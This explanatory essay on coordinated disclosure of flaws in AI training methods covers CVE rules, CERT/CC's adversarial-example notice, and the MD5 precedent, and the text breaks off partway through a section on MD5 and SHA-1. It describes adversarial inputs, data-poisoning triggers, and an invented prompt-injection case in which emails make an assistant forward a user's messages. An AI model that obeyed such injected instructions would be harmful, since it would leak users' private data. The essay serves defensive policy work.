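# When and to whom to disclose a flaw in an AI training method

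## Coordinated disclosure and flaws in training methods

Coordinated disclosure means telling the people who can fix a security flaw before telling the public, and agreeing with them when to publish. It was developed for software products. Someone who finds a flaw in a program reports it privately to the organisation that maintains the program, which prepares a fix. The fix and a description of the flaw then come out together. This gives users a chance to protect themselves before attackers learn the details, and the agreed date discourages the maintainer from shelving the report.

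Flaws in training methods fit this arrangement badly. A training method is a reusable procedure for producing AI models, such as an optimiser (the rule that adjusts a model as it learns), a way of collecting data, or a form of fine-tuning. Researchers publish these methods, and many developers adopt them, often with their own changes. No single organisation can correct a flawed method for everybody, and models already trained with it keep the flaw after the method changes.

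### One bug from report to advisory

curl is a free tool for transferring data over the internet, and its library, libcurl, sits inside a great many other programs. On 30 September 2023 Jay Satiro reported to the curl project a memory error in the way curl talks to SOCKS5 proxies, which are intermediary servers that pass traffic on. Such a proxy accepts host names of at most 255 bytes. curl should have looked up any longer name itself and sent the proxy only the resulting address, but a bug could defeat that step, and the long name then overran the memory set aside for it. Attackers can sometimes use an overrun of this sort to run code of their own. The maintainer's account, *How I made a heap overflow in curl* (2023), ranks it as the worst security problem in curl for a long time.

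The curl project (2023) published the timeline with its advisory. On 3 October, three days after the report, it alerted a private mailing list of distributors, who package curl for Linux and similar operating systems. The early notice let them prepare updated packages, as Help Net Security explained in *Curl project squashes high-severity bug in omnipresent libcurl library*. On 11 October the project released the advisory together with curl 8.4.0, which returns an error when a name is too long.

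Satiro, who also wrote the patch, was the finder, the person or group that discovers and reports a flaw. The curl project was the supplier, the organisation that makes or maintains an affected product and can change it. The distributors were downstream parties, meaning anyone who builds on, deploys or relies on an affected component. The distributors knew of the flaw for eight days before the public did. Those eight days were the embargo, the period in which recipients of a report agree not to publish it. The flaw also has a CVE ID, CVE-2023-38545, a public identifier in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list that lets administrators and scanning tools refer to the bug by the same name.

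This case did not need a coordinator, a neutral body that passes a report to several affected parties. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done this since 1988. Finders turn to it when a supplier does not answer or when too many suppliers share a flaw for the finder to contact them all.

The curl advisory gave users four options. Upgrading and applying the patch to an older version are both fixes because they remove the flaw. The other two options were to avoid the two proxy settings that expose it. These are mitigations, because they leave the faulty code in place but make it harder for attackers to reach.

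### How long finders wait

The curl project needed eleven days, but published policies allow for slower suppliers. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists, because finders who see no responsible route to publication often publish on their own to pressure the supplier to act. It considers 45 days already hard for a large organisation to meet and expects no benefit from a shorter limit. Before publishing, it informs anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution, which can include suppliers whose products turn out to be unaffected. It publishes sooner when attackers are already using a flaw, and later when the fix requires a change to a standard or to the core of an operating system.

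The best-known disclosure deadline, Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, is out of date. Project Zero is a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in Google's and other organisations' products. Under the policy, a supplier had 90 days to produce a patch, and the team published details 30 days after the patch appeared, so a flaw patched on day 47 became public on day 77. On 13 November 2026 the team dropped the extra 30 days. According to *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026), it now publishes details 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not it has been patched. The limit falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

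Silvanovich's reasons are all about AI. Language models help attackers find the same bugs sooner, and help them work backwards from a patch to the flaw so quickly that withholding details for a month after the patch gives users a false sense of secrecy. The team phased the change in because suppliers objected to an immediate cut, partly out of worry that suppliers who cannot meet a deadline may stop trying to. The same worry applies to training methods, where a fix can require a new training run.

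Operating-system distributors work with much shorter embargoes. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets a maximum of 14 days for the mailing list that curl used, with fewer than seven preferred. The limit can be this short because reporters should normally go to the software's own developers first, which leaves the distributors only to package and test a fix. Embargoes mostly stay within the limit. Openwall (2026) logged 139 reports between January and October 2026, with a median embargo of 6.7 days. The longest lasted almost 58 days, but that report was dismissed as "AI slop" in the eventual public posting. Some of the other long entries also overstate how long the flaws stayed secret. A flaw in the text editor GNU sed took 32 days to reach the public list, although a notice had appeared elsewhere after 11.

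AI developers now find flaws in other people's software on a large scale, and two of them publish rules for disclosing those flaws. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, allows 90 days for anything it reports before 1 January 2027. From that date it will allow 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 for the rest, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). If a maintainer does not respond within 15 days, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator. Anthropic and Project Zero both cite the growing chance of rediscovery, in which someone else independently finds a flaw that is still secret, but they disagree on two points. Anthropic will still hold back full technical details for 30 days after a patch so that downstream users can install it, and it sets deadlines by severity. Silvanovich considers severity a poor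 guide because a severe bug is no more likely than a mild one to be found by someone else.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) commits to no timetable. Reports start private and usually stay private until the supplier consents to publication. OpenAI reserves the right to publish, or to inform bodies such as national response teams, if attackers are exploiting the flaw, if the supplier cannot be reached or is unlikely to act, or if OpenAI judges disclosure essential to protect users or the public. Some maintainers have begun to doubt whether secrecy has any value. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes one who was tempted to treat every flaw found with a language model as trivially discoverable and to stop bothering with embargoes.

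These deadlines become negotiable when a flaw affects more than a single product. CERT/CC extends its schedule for changes to standards, and Anthropic will agree a separate timeline with the supplier when a flaw requires a change to a specification. For a pattern that affects many projects, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* commits the company to try to notify every affected maintainer before publication, but sets no fixed number of days. Both companies' policies cover only software, so a flaw in a fine-tuning recipe would fall under them only if someone could identify a program that contained it.

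### When many suppliers share a flaw

The international standards on disclosure mostly address one finder dealing with one supplier. For cases with more parties, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a global association of security teams, worked with a US government agency on *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020), which classifies suppliers by their place in the supply chain. An upstream supplier provides a component, and a downstream supplier builds it into a product. Peers use the same component or have each written their own version of the same technology. AI developers who follow the same published training recipe are peers in this sense.

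Other suppliers affected by a flaw are easy to miss, even when the flaw is public. A flaw now known as "httpoxy", in a common way of connecting web servers to programs, was discovered in 2001 and rediscovered many times. Nobody checked whether other implementations shared it until 2016, when an exploit turned up in real use and the investigation produced 14 CVE IDs. Similarly, one program that looks up internet domain names gained a defence against a forgery attack in 1999, and people recommended the defence on public mailing lists, yet many other such programs lacked it until a researcher demonstrated a practical attack in 2008. In both cases the information was available for years, but nobody took it to each affected supplier and persuaded them that it applied.

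FIRST mainly recommends using a coordinator, because a finder can't see everyone who uses a shared component. Timing also matters, because one supplier's published fix can reveal the same flaw in a competitor's product. When so many parties are involved that the flaw would be hard to keep secret, FIRST suggests a limited early notice that names the product and the worst-case impact but gives no hint of how to exploit the flaw. The OpenSSL project, which maintains a widely used encryption library, did something similar in April 2016, when it gave users five days' warning of important fixes. In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial of a related idea, in which it announces within about a week of each report which supplier received it, which product it concerns and when the deadline expires (Willis, 2025). Both kinds of early notice require a product to name.

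FIRST's guidelines normally call for no coordination when a supplier catches a flaw before its product has any users, but they make an exception if the flaw could exist in a similar "product, protocol, or algorithm". A training method is an algorithm in the broad sense, so in principle the exception covers flaws in training methods.

### How developers make a model, and where flaws enter

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand. Training usually starts with data collection, in which software gathers text, images or code, much of it from the public web, and filters remove duplicates and junk. A flaw can enter at this stage if the procedure lets in material that an outsider has planted or fails to remove private information.

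In pretraining, the model learns to predict the data, typically by guessing the next fragment of a text. After each batch of guesses the optimiser nudges the weights in the direction that reduces the error. In its simplest form the rule is

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

where the gradient measures how the error changes as each weight changes, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Training repeats this an enormous number of times. The rule reduces the error on the training data and does nothing else, so a model can meet its target in ways that nobody wanted, for instance by storing whole passages word for word.

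Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of examples chosen to teach a task or a manner of answering, and can disrupt behaviour the examples don't cover. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a person or a program scores them, and the optimiser makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the scoring rewards answers that merely look right, the model learns to produce those. Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs, usually to get a smaller and cheaper model. The student may learn the teacher's faults along with its skills.

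Each stage of training starts from the weights or data from earlier stages. A flaw that enters early can therefore pass into everything developers later build on the model, including products from companies that had no part in the original training.

### Bugs in the library and flaws in the procedure

Security practice already has a vocabulary for flaws at different depths. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) used it to separate four levels and ask how far that practice could extend to machine learning.

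A configuration flaw is in how someone has set up a particular system. The software is sound, but an administrator has, for example, left a critical folder open for anyone to change. An implementation flaw, like the curl bug, is in the code itself, and a supplier can describe it by listing the affected versions. A protocol flaw is in an agreed way for devices to communicate, such as Bluetooth, and every product that follows the protocol has the flaw. An algorithm flaw is in the underlying procedure that protocols use. When cryptographers found weaknesses in the DES encryption algorithm in the early 1990s, every protocol that used DES was weak too, and so was every product that implemented those protocols.

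Every level except the protocol level has a clear counterpart in training. A team that sets its data filter too loosely has made a configuration error. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, has had ordinary implementation bugs, including a buffer overflow, a memory error of the same family as curl's. Spring and colleagues note that existing practice handles such bugs without trouble. Google can correct the code and list the affected versions, and users can upgrade.

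Now suppose that the library implements the optimiser's rule exactly as published, and the rule itself leaves models open to attack. Google has no faulty code to correct, and any other library or new program that follows the rule will produce the same weakness. This is an algorithm-level flaw, meaning that the flaw is in the procedure itself and faithful implementations inherit it. The distinction between algorithm and implementation is not always clear. If the weakness comes from one of the library's default settings, its maintainers can protect many future users by changing the default, but developers who chose the setting themselves will need to be told another way.

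### What a training method lacks

Coordinated disclosure starts when the finder of a flaw reports it to a supplier. Protocols usually have one, since a designer or a standards body maintains the specification, and the practice of giving a protocol flaw a single CVE ID reflects that responsibility. A training method may have only a paper, whose authors can publish a correction but cannot alter anyone else's training run. Library maintainers control the code, and each developer controls its own models, so anyone the finder contacts can address only part of the problem.

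The finder also needs to know which products are affected. Even for curl the list was incomplete, because many developers include libcurl in their programs without advertising it. A list of affected models would be much less complete. Developers of commercial models seldom publish their full training recipes, and those who use a published method often vary it, so a finder may have to test models one by one or ask the developers. Other companies then adapt a model for their own customers. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warned in *Securing AI* that such tailoring makes it harder to verify whether a base model, or anything built from it, is secure.

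Installing curl 8.4.0 replaced the faulty code, but correcting a training method changes only models trained afterward, because the flaw's effect is already in the weights of existing ones. Spring and colleagues define a fix as removing the vulnerable code or retiring the vulnerable system. For a trained model, that generally means retraining or withdrawing it. The amount of retraining depends on the stage where the flaw occurred. A developer who kept a copy of the weights from before a faulty fine-tuning step can repeat that step alone, while a flaw in pretraining may require repeating most of the work. Without retraining or withdrawing the model, developers can still use mitigations, such as filtering its inputs and outputs.

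CSET looked at machine-learning flaws in general and found that patches often fix the flaw only partly, and cost money or reduce performance. It recommended that disclosures put mitigations first and inform users and their security teams as well as suppliers. If the supplier cannot remove the flaw, users must decide whether to keep relying on the model, and they cannot do that unless they are told about the flaw.

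### Whom to tell, and when

CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* reduces the process to a loop in which whoever holds the information keeps asking "who else should I tell?" until the answer is no one. For curl, the answers were the project, the distributors and the public. For a training method, they could include the researchers who developed it, library maintainers, every developer that might have used it, the companies that build on those developers' models, and governments. Many of these parties compete with one another. A leak becomes more likely with each party told, but leaving one out means that someone keeps training new models with a method others know to be faulty, and those models will still have the flaw long after the embargo ends.

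How long an embargo should last depends on what the recipients can do during it. Openwall asks anyone about to post to the distributors' list to consider "what reasonable action they may take within the embargo period". In curl's case, the distributors could build and test packages, and eight days were enough. A developer that can filter a model's outputs might need a few weeks, but one that has to repeat pretraining may need many months, longer than any of the standard deadlines allows, and its existing model may stay in use throughout.

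## The 2020 CERT/CC notice on gradient descent and the CVE rules

On 19 March 2020 CERT/CC published VU#425163, a notice about a flaw in gradient descent, the optimiser's basic rule for updating a model's weights. Developers use gradient descent to train nearly all neural networks, the kind of model behind most modern AI. CERT/CC warned that an attacker who can influence what such a model classifies can force it to give wrong answers. In 2020 it was CERT/CC's only notice about a flaw in a machine-learning algorithm.

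### The flaw in words and symbols

The notice covers classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into classes. Write x for an input, expressed as a list of numbers such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and y for its correct label. The network is a function f, whose answer depends on x and on the weights θ. A loss function L measures how far that answer is from the correct label. Ideally, developers would find the weights with the lowest average loss over all the inputs the model could meet:

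θ* = the θ that minimises E[ L( f(θ, x), y ) ]

Here E stands for the average. Finding θ* exactly usually takes too much computation, so developers use gradient descent to reach weights that are good enough, written θ̂. The flaw is in the network with those weights. An attacker can start from an input x and find another input x′ such that

|x − x′| < ε, while f(θ̂, x) = y and f(θ̂, x′) = y′

where ε is a limit on the size of the change and y′ is a wrong label of the attacker's choosing. CERT/CC calls ε "arbitrary", but it cannot be as small as anyone likes. A network's scores change continuously with its input, so an input that it classifies firmly keeps its label under a tiny enough change. The claim makes sense if ε is a limit that a tester sets in advance, such as a change too faint for a person to notice.

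A much simpler classifier shows how small changes add up. Suppose it takes 10,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, multiplies each by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, and outputs "cat" if the total is above zero. For one photograph the total is 0.8. An attacker shifts every pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the total. This reduces the total by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, to −0.2, so the classifier no longer outputs "cat", although each pixel has moved by only a hundredth of its range. Neural networks are more complicated, but an attacker with access to the weights can use the same calculus as training to find the most damaging direction for each pixel.

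The attacks CERT/CC knew of took from seconds to weeks to compute on ordinary hardware. They were easier for attackers who knew something about the training data or the model, though some succeeded with only indirect access. Altered audio could make speech recognition transcribe words the attacker chose, and specially made eyeglass frames could make facial recognition identify the wearer as someone else. In a March 2019 demonstration on a closed course, stickers on the road made a Tesla on Autopilot change lanes. By January 2020 researchers had achieved similar results with projected images.

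### Advice without a fix, and no suppliers notified

CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution and recommended only mitigations for existing models. One was adversarial training, in which developers train the model further with deliberately altered inputs among the examples, followed by tests against known attacks. This makes a model much harder to fool but doesn't guarantee that it is safe. CERT/CC also advised placing the model inside a system that protects it from manipulation, as with any other software. It warned that two other proposed defences, processing the inputs beforehand and obscuring the gradient, fail once an attacker knows about them.

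CERT/CC notified no suppliers and listed none, because the notice described the problem only in general terms. The Autopilot example does name a product, so the list could have had at least one entry, though suppliers' secrecy about their algorithms would have kept it incomplete. An embargo would also have had nothing to protect, because researchers had been publishing attacks on machine-learning algorithms since at least 2004.

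The severity score on the notice is 0 because nobody had scored the flaw. All of the score's components are blank.

### What an ID for an algorithm would change

Three of the notice's four authors also helped write the paper by Spring, Galyardt and two colleagues, which appeared later in 2020. Spring and colleagues asked what would happen if flaws in machine-learning algorithms received CVE IDs, using VU#425163 as the test case. They chose CVE IDs because security teams organise much of their work around them. The US National Vulnerability Database requires an ID for every entry, and federal agencies told to patch all known vulnerabilities usually take "known" to mean listed there. Commercial scanners match the software on a machine to a list of IDs, so both the agencies and the scanners can easily miss a flaw without one.

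A flaw that gets an ID normally also gets a severity score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard formula that rates flaws from 0 to 10 on a reasonable worst case. Spring and colleagues applied the formula literally. They gave the highest value to each measure of how easy the flaw is to exploit, because an attacker might force a misclassification over a network, automatically, without logging in or needing any action by the user. Fooling the algorithm can also change the behaviour of a whole car or robot, which raises the score again. They rated the harm to integrity as high because the answers are wrong, and the harm to availability as high because a car might crash. Even with no harm to confidentiality, the score was 10.0.

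They doubted that this score was reasonable, because an algorithm can end up in so many products that a "reasonable" worst case means very little. The same flaw might be trivial in a photo album and lethal in a car. They suspected that the problem was CVSS itself, which already had critics in fields such as medical devices and industrial control. A security team that prioritized its work by score would still have put gradient descent at the top of its list.

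The team would then have had trouble finding the affected systems. No register recorded which products used which algorithms, and a scanner cannot usually detect how a supplier trained a model. Staff would have had to annotate their own inventories by hand. Suppliers might have resisted even that, arguing that an ID attached to their product revealed a trade secret. Spring and colleagues saw a risk that algorithms would get IDs that nobody ever matched to deployed systems. Alternatively, organisations might learn which of their systems were vulnerable but have no fix to apply, although they could still decide that a system was no longer worth the risk.

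Research culture was another obstacle. Spring and colleagues described the field of attacks on machine learning as working under a "zero notification paradigm", in which researchers publish without first warning those who develop or use an algorithm. By one widely followed count, the field had produced more than 1,900 papers since 2014. Its researchers would probably have been puzzled to see an ID assigned to something they had known about for years. If a new flaw of this kind appeared in a paper and received an ID overnight, suppliers used to advance notice would learn of it at the same time as everyone else. Spring and colleagues were almost certain that the two sets of norms would conflict, but did not predict which would prevail.

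They also tried assigning IDs to trained models. Their example was a T-shirt pattern that kept two publicly available object detectors from recognizing the person wearing it. The advice could then be specific, since a building's operator could ban such patterns by requiring uniforms, or switch to infrared cameras, which are harder to fool with a printed shirt. But one popular algorithm can produce many vulnerable models, so this approach would create far more records, and researchers might stop sharing models if an ID seemed to discredit their work. An ID for a training method can warn people who have not yet trained a model, while IDs for individual models are more useful to the people running them.

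### The argument under the 2020 rules

A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) is an organisation allowed to assign CVE IDs. CERT/CC is one, so it could have considered assigning an ID to VU#425163 itself. Spring and colleagues checked the flaw against the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Rules* (2020), which had taken effect on 5 March, two weeks before the notice.

The first question was whether the flaw in gradient descent counted as a vulnerability. Under the CVE rules, a flaw counted if the product's owner considered it a vulnerability, but nobody owns gradient descent, whose basic form for neural networks dates from the late 1980s. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) could also recognise a vulnerability if a flaw violated a product's security policy. For a classifier, an acceptable error rate might count as such a policy, which an attacker could violate by supplying inputs that would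 otherwise be rare. Finally, a CNA could use its discretion when a flaw had a negative impact.

Under the 2020 rules, the number of IDs for a flaw in a shared function or specification depended on whether there was a secure way to implement that function or specification. If there was, each faulty implementation got its own ID, and otherwise the flaw got a single ID. Spring and colleagues compared gradient descent with floating-point arithmetic, the way computers handle decimal numbers. Its known errors have caused vulnerabilities, but programmers also know how to use it safely, so each program that gets it wrong receives its own ID. Nobody knew a secure way to train a model with gradient descent, so Spring and colleagues concluded that the rules supported a single ID, in line with CVE-2004-2761, which covers a weakness in the cryptographic algorithm MD5.

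Several people at CERT/CC, including some of the paper's authors, disagreed and thought that such flaws might fit better in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a separate list of types of mistake. For example, "buffer overflow" is a CWE category, while an overflow in a particular program gets a CVE ID. They worried that the algorithm had no owner and that some models using it are hardly exposed to attackers. Many organisations also require staff to fix anything with a CVE ID promptly, which makes little sense when the only remedy is general protection around the model. The paper made no final recommendation.

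The CWE list already had a category for recognition systems that handle adversarial inputs badly, and it has since gained others for AI. MITRE (2024), the non-profit organisation that maintains the list, worked with an AI working group on an entry that draws on submissions about prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in text that a model reads. Developers can learn from such categories what to avoid, but customers cannot use them to check whether a particular product is affected, which is what CVE IDs are for.

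### Whether a training flaw counts today

The CVE Program's current *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*, which took effect on 25 August 2026, define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses "in a Product" that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. A training flaw that only makes a model less accurate therefore doesn't qualify. A flaw that lets an outsider extract private data could qualify, but it is unclear whether the product is the method or the model. A published method resembles a protocol specification, and Spring and colleagues read the 2020 rules as treating protocols and cryptographic algorithms as products. The 2026 text doesn't mention training methods, so a CNA would have to reason by analogy.

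Under rule 4.1.6, CNAs should not normally count a way around a detection or protection technique as a vulnerability if everyone understands the technique to be imperfect. Such techniques include models that detect malicious software and, arguably, training a model to refuse dangerous requests. A new way around either would usually not qualify for an ID. The rule makes an exception for techniques that are "fundamentally ineffective". A finder could argue that this exception applies to a training method that could never produce reliable refusals, but the rule gives no failure rate at which a defence counts as fundamentally ineffective.

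Rule 4.1.13 lets CNAs recognise new vulnerabilities that arise because the world has changed. Its examples include cryptographic algorithms that faster computers have made insecure, such as MD5. The same reasoning could cover a training method that was reasonable when researchers published it but became dangerous once attackers learned to exploit it, or once developers used it in products that could do more harm. The rule allows a CNA to accept this argument but doesn't require it to.

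Under rule 4.2.3, which mentions AI and machine learning by name, CNAs must not decide for or against an ID solely because of the type of technology. Members of the CVE Board discussed this neutrality as part of the 2024 version of the rules in *Expected Impact of the CNA Rules 4.0*, an episode of the We Speak CVE podcast. A CNA cannot refuse a report just because the flaw is in a model, but the finder still has to show that the flaw meets the definition of a vulnerability.

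The current rules also weaken one of the objections CERT/CC staff raised in 2020, because under rule 4.2.7 CNAs should assign an ID whether or not a fix is available. Organisations with strict patching policies would still face the practical problem of an ID with no fix, because the CVE Program cannot change those policies.

### An invented flaw under rule 4.2.14

Rule 4.2.14 covers flaws that a product inherits from another product's functionality or specification. It keeps the distinction that Spring and colleagues relied on in 2020.

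Suppose a paper describes a recipe for fine-tuning models into email assistants. The recipe's training examples mix the user's instructions into the text of the emails, so the model learns to follow instructions wherever they appear. An attacker can then send an email telling the assistant to forward the user's recent messages, and the assistant forwards them. Companies A, B, C and D each sell an assistant trained with their own code, which they wrote from the paper. The harm to confidentiality is clear, so assume that a CNA accepts the flaw as a vulnerability and the recipe as a product.

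Suppose also that the recipe works equally well if developers keep instructions in a separate field, and that models trained this way ignore orders inside emails. A and B mixed instructions with other text, while C kept them separate. Because the method can be used safely, the CNA must assign a separate ID to each known vulnerable implementation. A's and B's assistants each get an ID, and C's gets none. If D also mixed instructions with other text but nobody has tested its assistant, that assistant gets no ID either, so D's customers won't find a record of the flaw.

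Customers of A and B can use these IDs to look up their product and see whether a corrected version exists. The IDs are less useful to a developer who is about to adopt the recipe, because each record is about an assistant. The rules encourage CNAs to explain how related IDs connect, and a careful CNA would mention the recipe in both records if it knew that both companies had used it.

The result is different if the recipe works only because it mixes instructions into the emails, so that every model trained with it obeys an attacker's orders. There is then no secure way to use the method, so the CNA must assign a single ID. The ID covers all four companies, including C, which can no longer avoid the flaw by formatting its examples differently, and D, whose assistant nobody has tested. A developer who searches for the recipe finds the warning before training anything. D's customers benefit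 only if they know that D used the recipe, which D may never have disclosed.

Finders will often not know which of these situations they are in. A finder can show that a safe variant exists by building one, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. Under rule 4.2.14, a CNA that is uncertain should assign a separate ID to each known vulnerable implementation. A flaw in a training method would therefore tend to enter the CVE list as separate records for individual products, at least until researchers understood it well. Gradient descent may be easier to classify than most methods, because researchers had spent years looking for a complete defence without finding one.

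Under the neighbouring rule 4.2.13, products that are vulnerable because they share faulty code must share one ID. If A and B had both used a training script released with the paper, the fault would be in shared code, but neither assistant would contain that code because the script would have run before either product shipped. The rule may have been written with libraries like libcurl in mind, and it fits them much better. A CNA would have to decide whether code used to make a product counts as part of it.

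### Doubtful cases and the need to name a product

Under rule 4.4.3, a CNA that cannot reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort should err on the side of assigning an ID, so that people can identify and discuss the problem. This helps anyone reporting a training flaw, since most of the difficulties above are doubts about classification. But the rule does not apply if the CNA sincerely concludes that the flaw is not a vulnerability.

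Rule 5.1.3 is less flexible because it requires a CVE record to identify at least one affected product, with details such as the supplier, name, version or date. A record that listed no suppliers, like VU#425163, would not meet this requirement unless the CVE Program accepted gradient descent itself as the product. The finder of the flaw in the email recipe could satisfy the rule by testing A's assistant and naming it as the affected product.

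The record can then list other products with the status "unknown", which may be permanent for a product that someone suspects but has not investigated. This would suit training methods well, because a finder who has tested two models and suspects ten others could list all twelve without claiming that every one is vulnerable. Suppliers of the ten untested models might object, since a public record would link their products to a flaw based only on a suspicion. Products that were never publicly available should not get IDs, so a company's internal models would normally stay off the list even if they were trained with the same method.

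### NVIDIA's case against IDs for models

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that nearly all CVE IDs proposed for models identify the wrong component. On this view, a model is a file of numbers that turns inputs into outputs as designed. Vulnerabilities belong to the frameworks that load the file and the applications that control who may query it and how its outputs are used. The paper compares the model to a database. If an attacker extracts records by sending commands through a website that doesn't check its input, the database has worked correctly, and the ID is assigned to the website.

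NVIDIA proposes asking two questions about any suggested CVE ID. The first is whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property. The second is whether the problem is specific enough to this model that an ID would help users find and correct it, rather than repeat that all models are open to a known type of attack. NVIDIA expects the answer to both to be no in almost every case. VU#425163 would fail the second question because it describes a weakness common to neural networks trained in the standard way, so an ID for it would give a security team very little to act on.

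The email recipe is harder to dismiss. NVIDIA could reasonably point out that the application let the model forward messages without asking the user, and that changing this would be the quickest protection. But models trained with the recipe obey an attacker's orders, while comparable models trained differently might not. With a CVE ID, buyers would know which models to avoid, and developers planning to use the same model in a different application would not have to rediscover the problem. Flaws in training methods often fall between NVIDIA's two categories because they affect many models but not all.

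NVIDIA makes one exception, for deliberate poisoning. If an attacker plants malicious training examples so that a model misbehaves when its input contains a hidden trigger, the resulting weights are a distinct object that people can track, and an ID may be worthwhile. Even then, NVIDIA thinks checking where data and models come from often works better. The exception is consistent with rule 4.1.8, which lets CNAs treat maliciously modified products as vulnerable. But intent seems to be the wrong test, because a customer whose model has a reproducible hidden trigger needs the same warning whether an attacker planted it or it resulted from a careless training recipe.

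NVIDIA sells much of the hardware that developers use to train and run models, and it releases its own models, so it has a commercial interest in keeping models off a public list of flaws. But it also produces frameworks, which would remain fully eligible for CVE IDs under its proposal. Others in the CVE Program have reached a similar view. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025), the programme's AI working group presented draft guidance in October 2025 on when AI flaws should get IDs, and told the board that most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. The group did not rule out flaws in models themselves, and its draft concentrated on prompt injection and on bugs in loading model files, neither of which is a flaw in a training method.

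The case for assignment rests on treating AI as software. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, argued in *Software Must Be Secure by Design and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* that AI engineers must adopt identifiers like CVE IDs, and that inventories of software components should include models and the data they depend on. Jonathan Spring, the first author of the 2020 thought experiment, co-wrote that piece, so it is not an independent opinion. An ID is much more useful when a customer can check it against a list of what a product contains, so the inventories would supply part of what the thought experiment found missing. To help with training methods, they would also have to record how developers trained each model. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* also favours bringing new AI vulnerability standards into the CVE Program. The company sells security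 products, so it has a commercial interest.

### How many AI flaws have IDs

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a group of AI agents to classify about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. Only about 1.57%, or roughly 2,000, were relevant to AI. Two-thirds of these (1.05% of the total) were conventional vulnerabilities in the software that AI products depend on. The other 0.52%, fewer than 700 records, involved attacks on AI itself, and these became more common from 2024. Maugeri concluded that current disclosure practice captures such attacks poorly and that many records contain too little detail to classify well.

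The total depends heavily on what counts as AI-related. In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues counted 2,130 AI-related CVEs in 2025, up 34.6% from the year before and more than Maugeri found in nearly five years. They work for a security vendor and highlight flaws in AI servers and agent software, which suggests a broader definition than Maugeri's. Neither figure shows how many records concern training methods. Maugeri's three categories were non-AI, AI supply chain and adversarial AI, and a flawed training method might have fallen into any of them.

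### A name without a deadline

Even if every flawed training method received a CVE ID, finders would still have to decide whom to warn and when. The CVE Program neither follows nor requires a particular disclosure policy. Its rules mention embargoes and agreed publication dates as common parts of such policies, but leave them to each CNA. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure*, a 2026 paper on flaws discovered by AI, treats notifying the supplier, releasing an advisory, reserving an ID and publishing the CVE record as four separate events that can happen at different times.

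The deadlines in the rules are for record-keeping. A CNA must publish the matching record within 72 hours of publicly disclosing an ID it assigned. By then the flaw is already public, and the record cannot be the first place where it appears. At a CVE Program forum in July (CVE Program, 2026), one speaker described CVE as a system for naming flaws, and another pointed out that organisations cannot tell from a record which flaw to deal with first.

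Rule 4.3.2 comes closest to specifying who gets a warning. It says that a CNA that is not the supplier of a vulnerable product should make a reasonable effort to notify the supplier. For the email recipe, a CNA that named only A's assistant could satisfy the rule by telling A. It would have no explicit duty to look for B or D, or to contact the researchers who wrote the recipe. The rules also let CNAs of last resort, which handle flaws that no other CNA covers, skip notifying suppliers outside the CNA system to save effort. One of these CNAs could well end up handling a flaw in a method that has no owner.

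AI companies may soon assign more CVE IDs themselves. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets terms for a six-month trial in which leading AI developers could assign IDs to flaws they find in other suppliers' products. They would have to notify suppliers before going public and identify each product by its repository or download. If a supplier is not a CNA, the developer could assign the ID after 72 hours, unless another CNA had already done so. That period gives the supplier a chance to choose who assigns the ID, but it is far too short for retraining a model under embargo. A training recipe that exists only as a paper has no repository or download to cite, so the developer would again have to report the flaw through a product.

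For many AI flaws, there may be no patch to wait for. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) describes a workshop whose participants discussed whether coordinated disclosure is feasible in such cases. Several also thought that AI vulnerabilities attract so much attention that companies have a strong incentive not to disclose them, and may even prefer not to look for them. A CVE ID could strengthen that incentive if the record names only one supplier when its competitors used the same training method and nobody has tested their models.

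## MD5 and SHA-1: open publication and withheld attack details

Spring and colleagues used CVE-2004-2761, which covers MD5, as their precedent for giving a whole algorithm one CVE ID. MD5 and its successor SHA-1 are hash functions, a basic tool of cryptography. Both have flaws in the algorithm itself, so no single supplier could fix every program that used them. Cryptographers published the weaknesses but sometimes held back material that would make an attack easy. Standards bodies and browser makers then pushed users towards other hash functions.

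### Hash functions, collisions and a forged certificate

A hash function turns an input of any length into a short, fixed-length output called a hash, which serves as a fingerprint of the input. An MD5 hash has 128 bits and a SHA-1 hash has 160. There are more possible inputs than hashes, so some pairs of inputs must share a hash, and such a pair is called a collision. If a hash function is sound, nobody can find a collision much faster than by trial and error, which takes about 2^(k/2) attempts for a hash of k bits, or 2^64 for MD5 and 2^80 for SHA-1. Finding an input that matches the hash of an existing document is far harder and takes about 2^k attempts.

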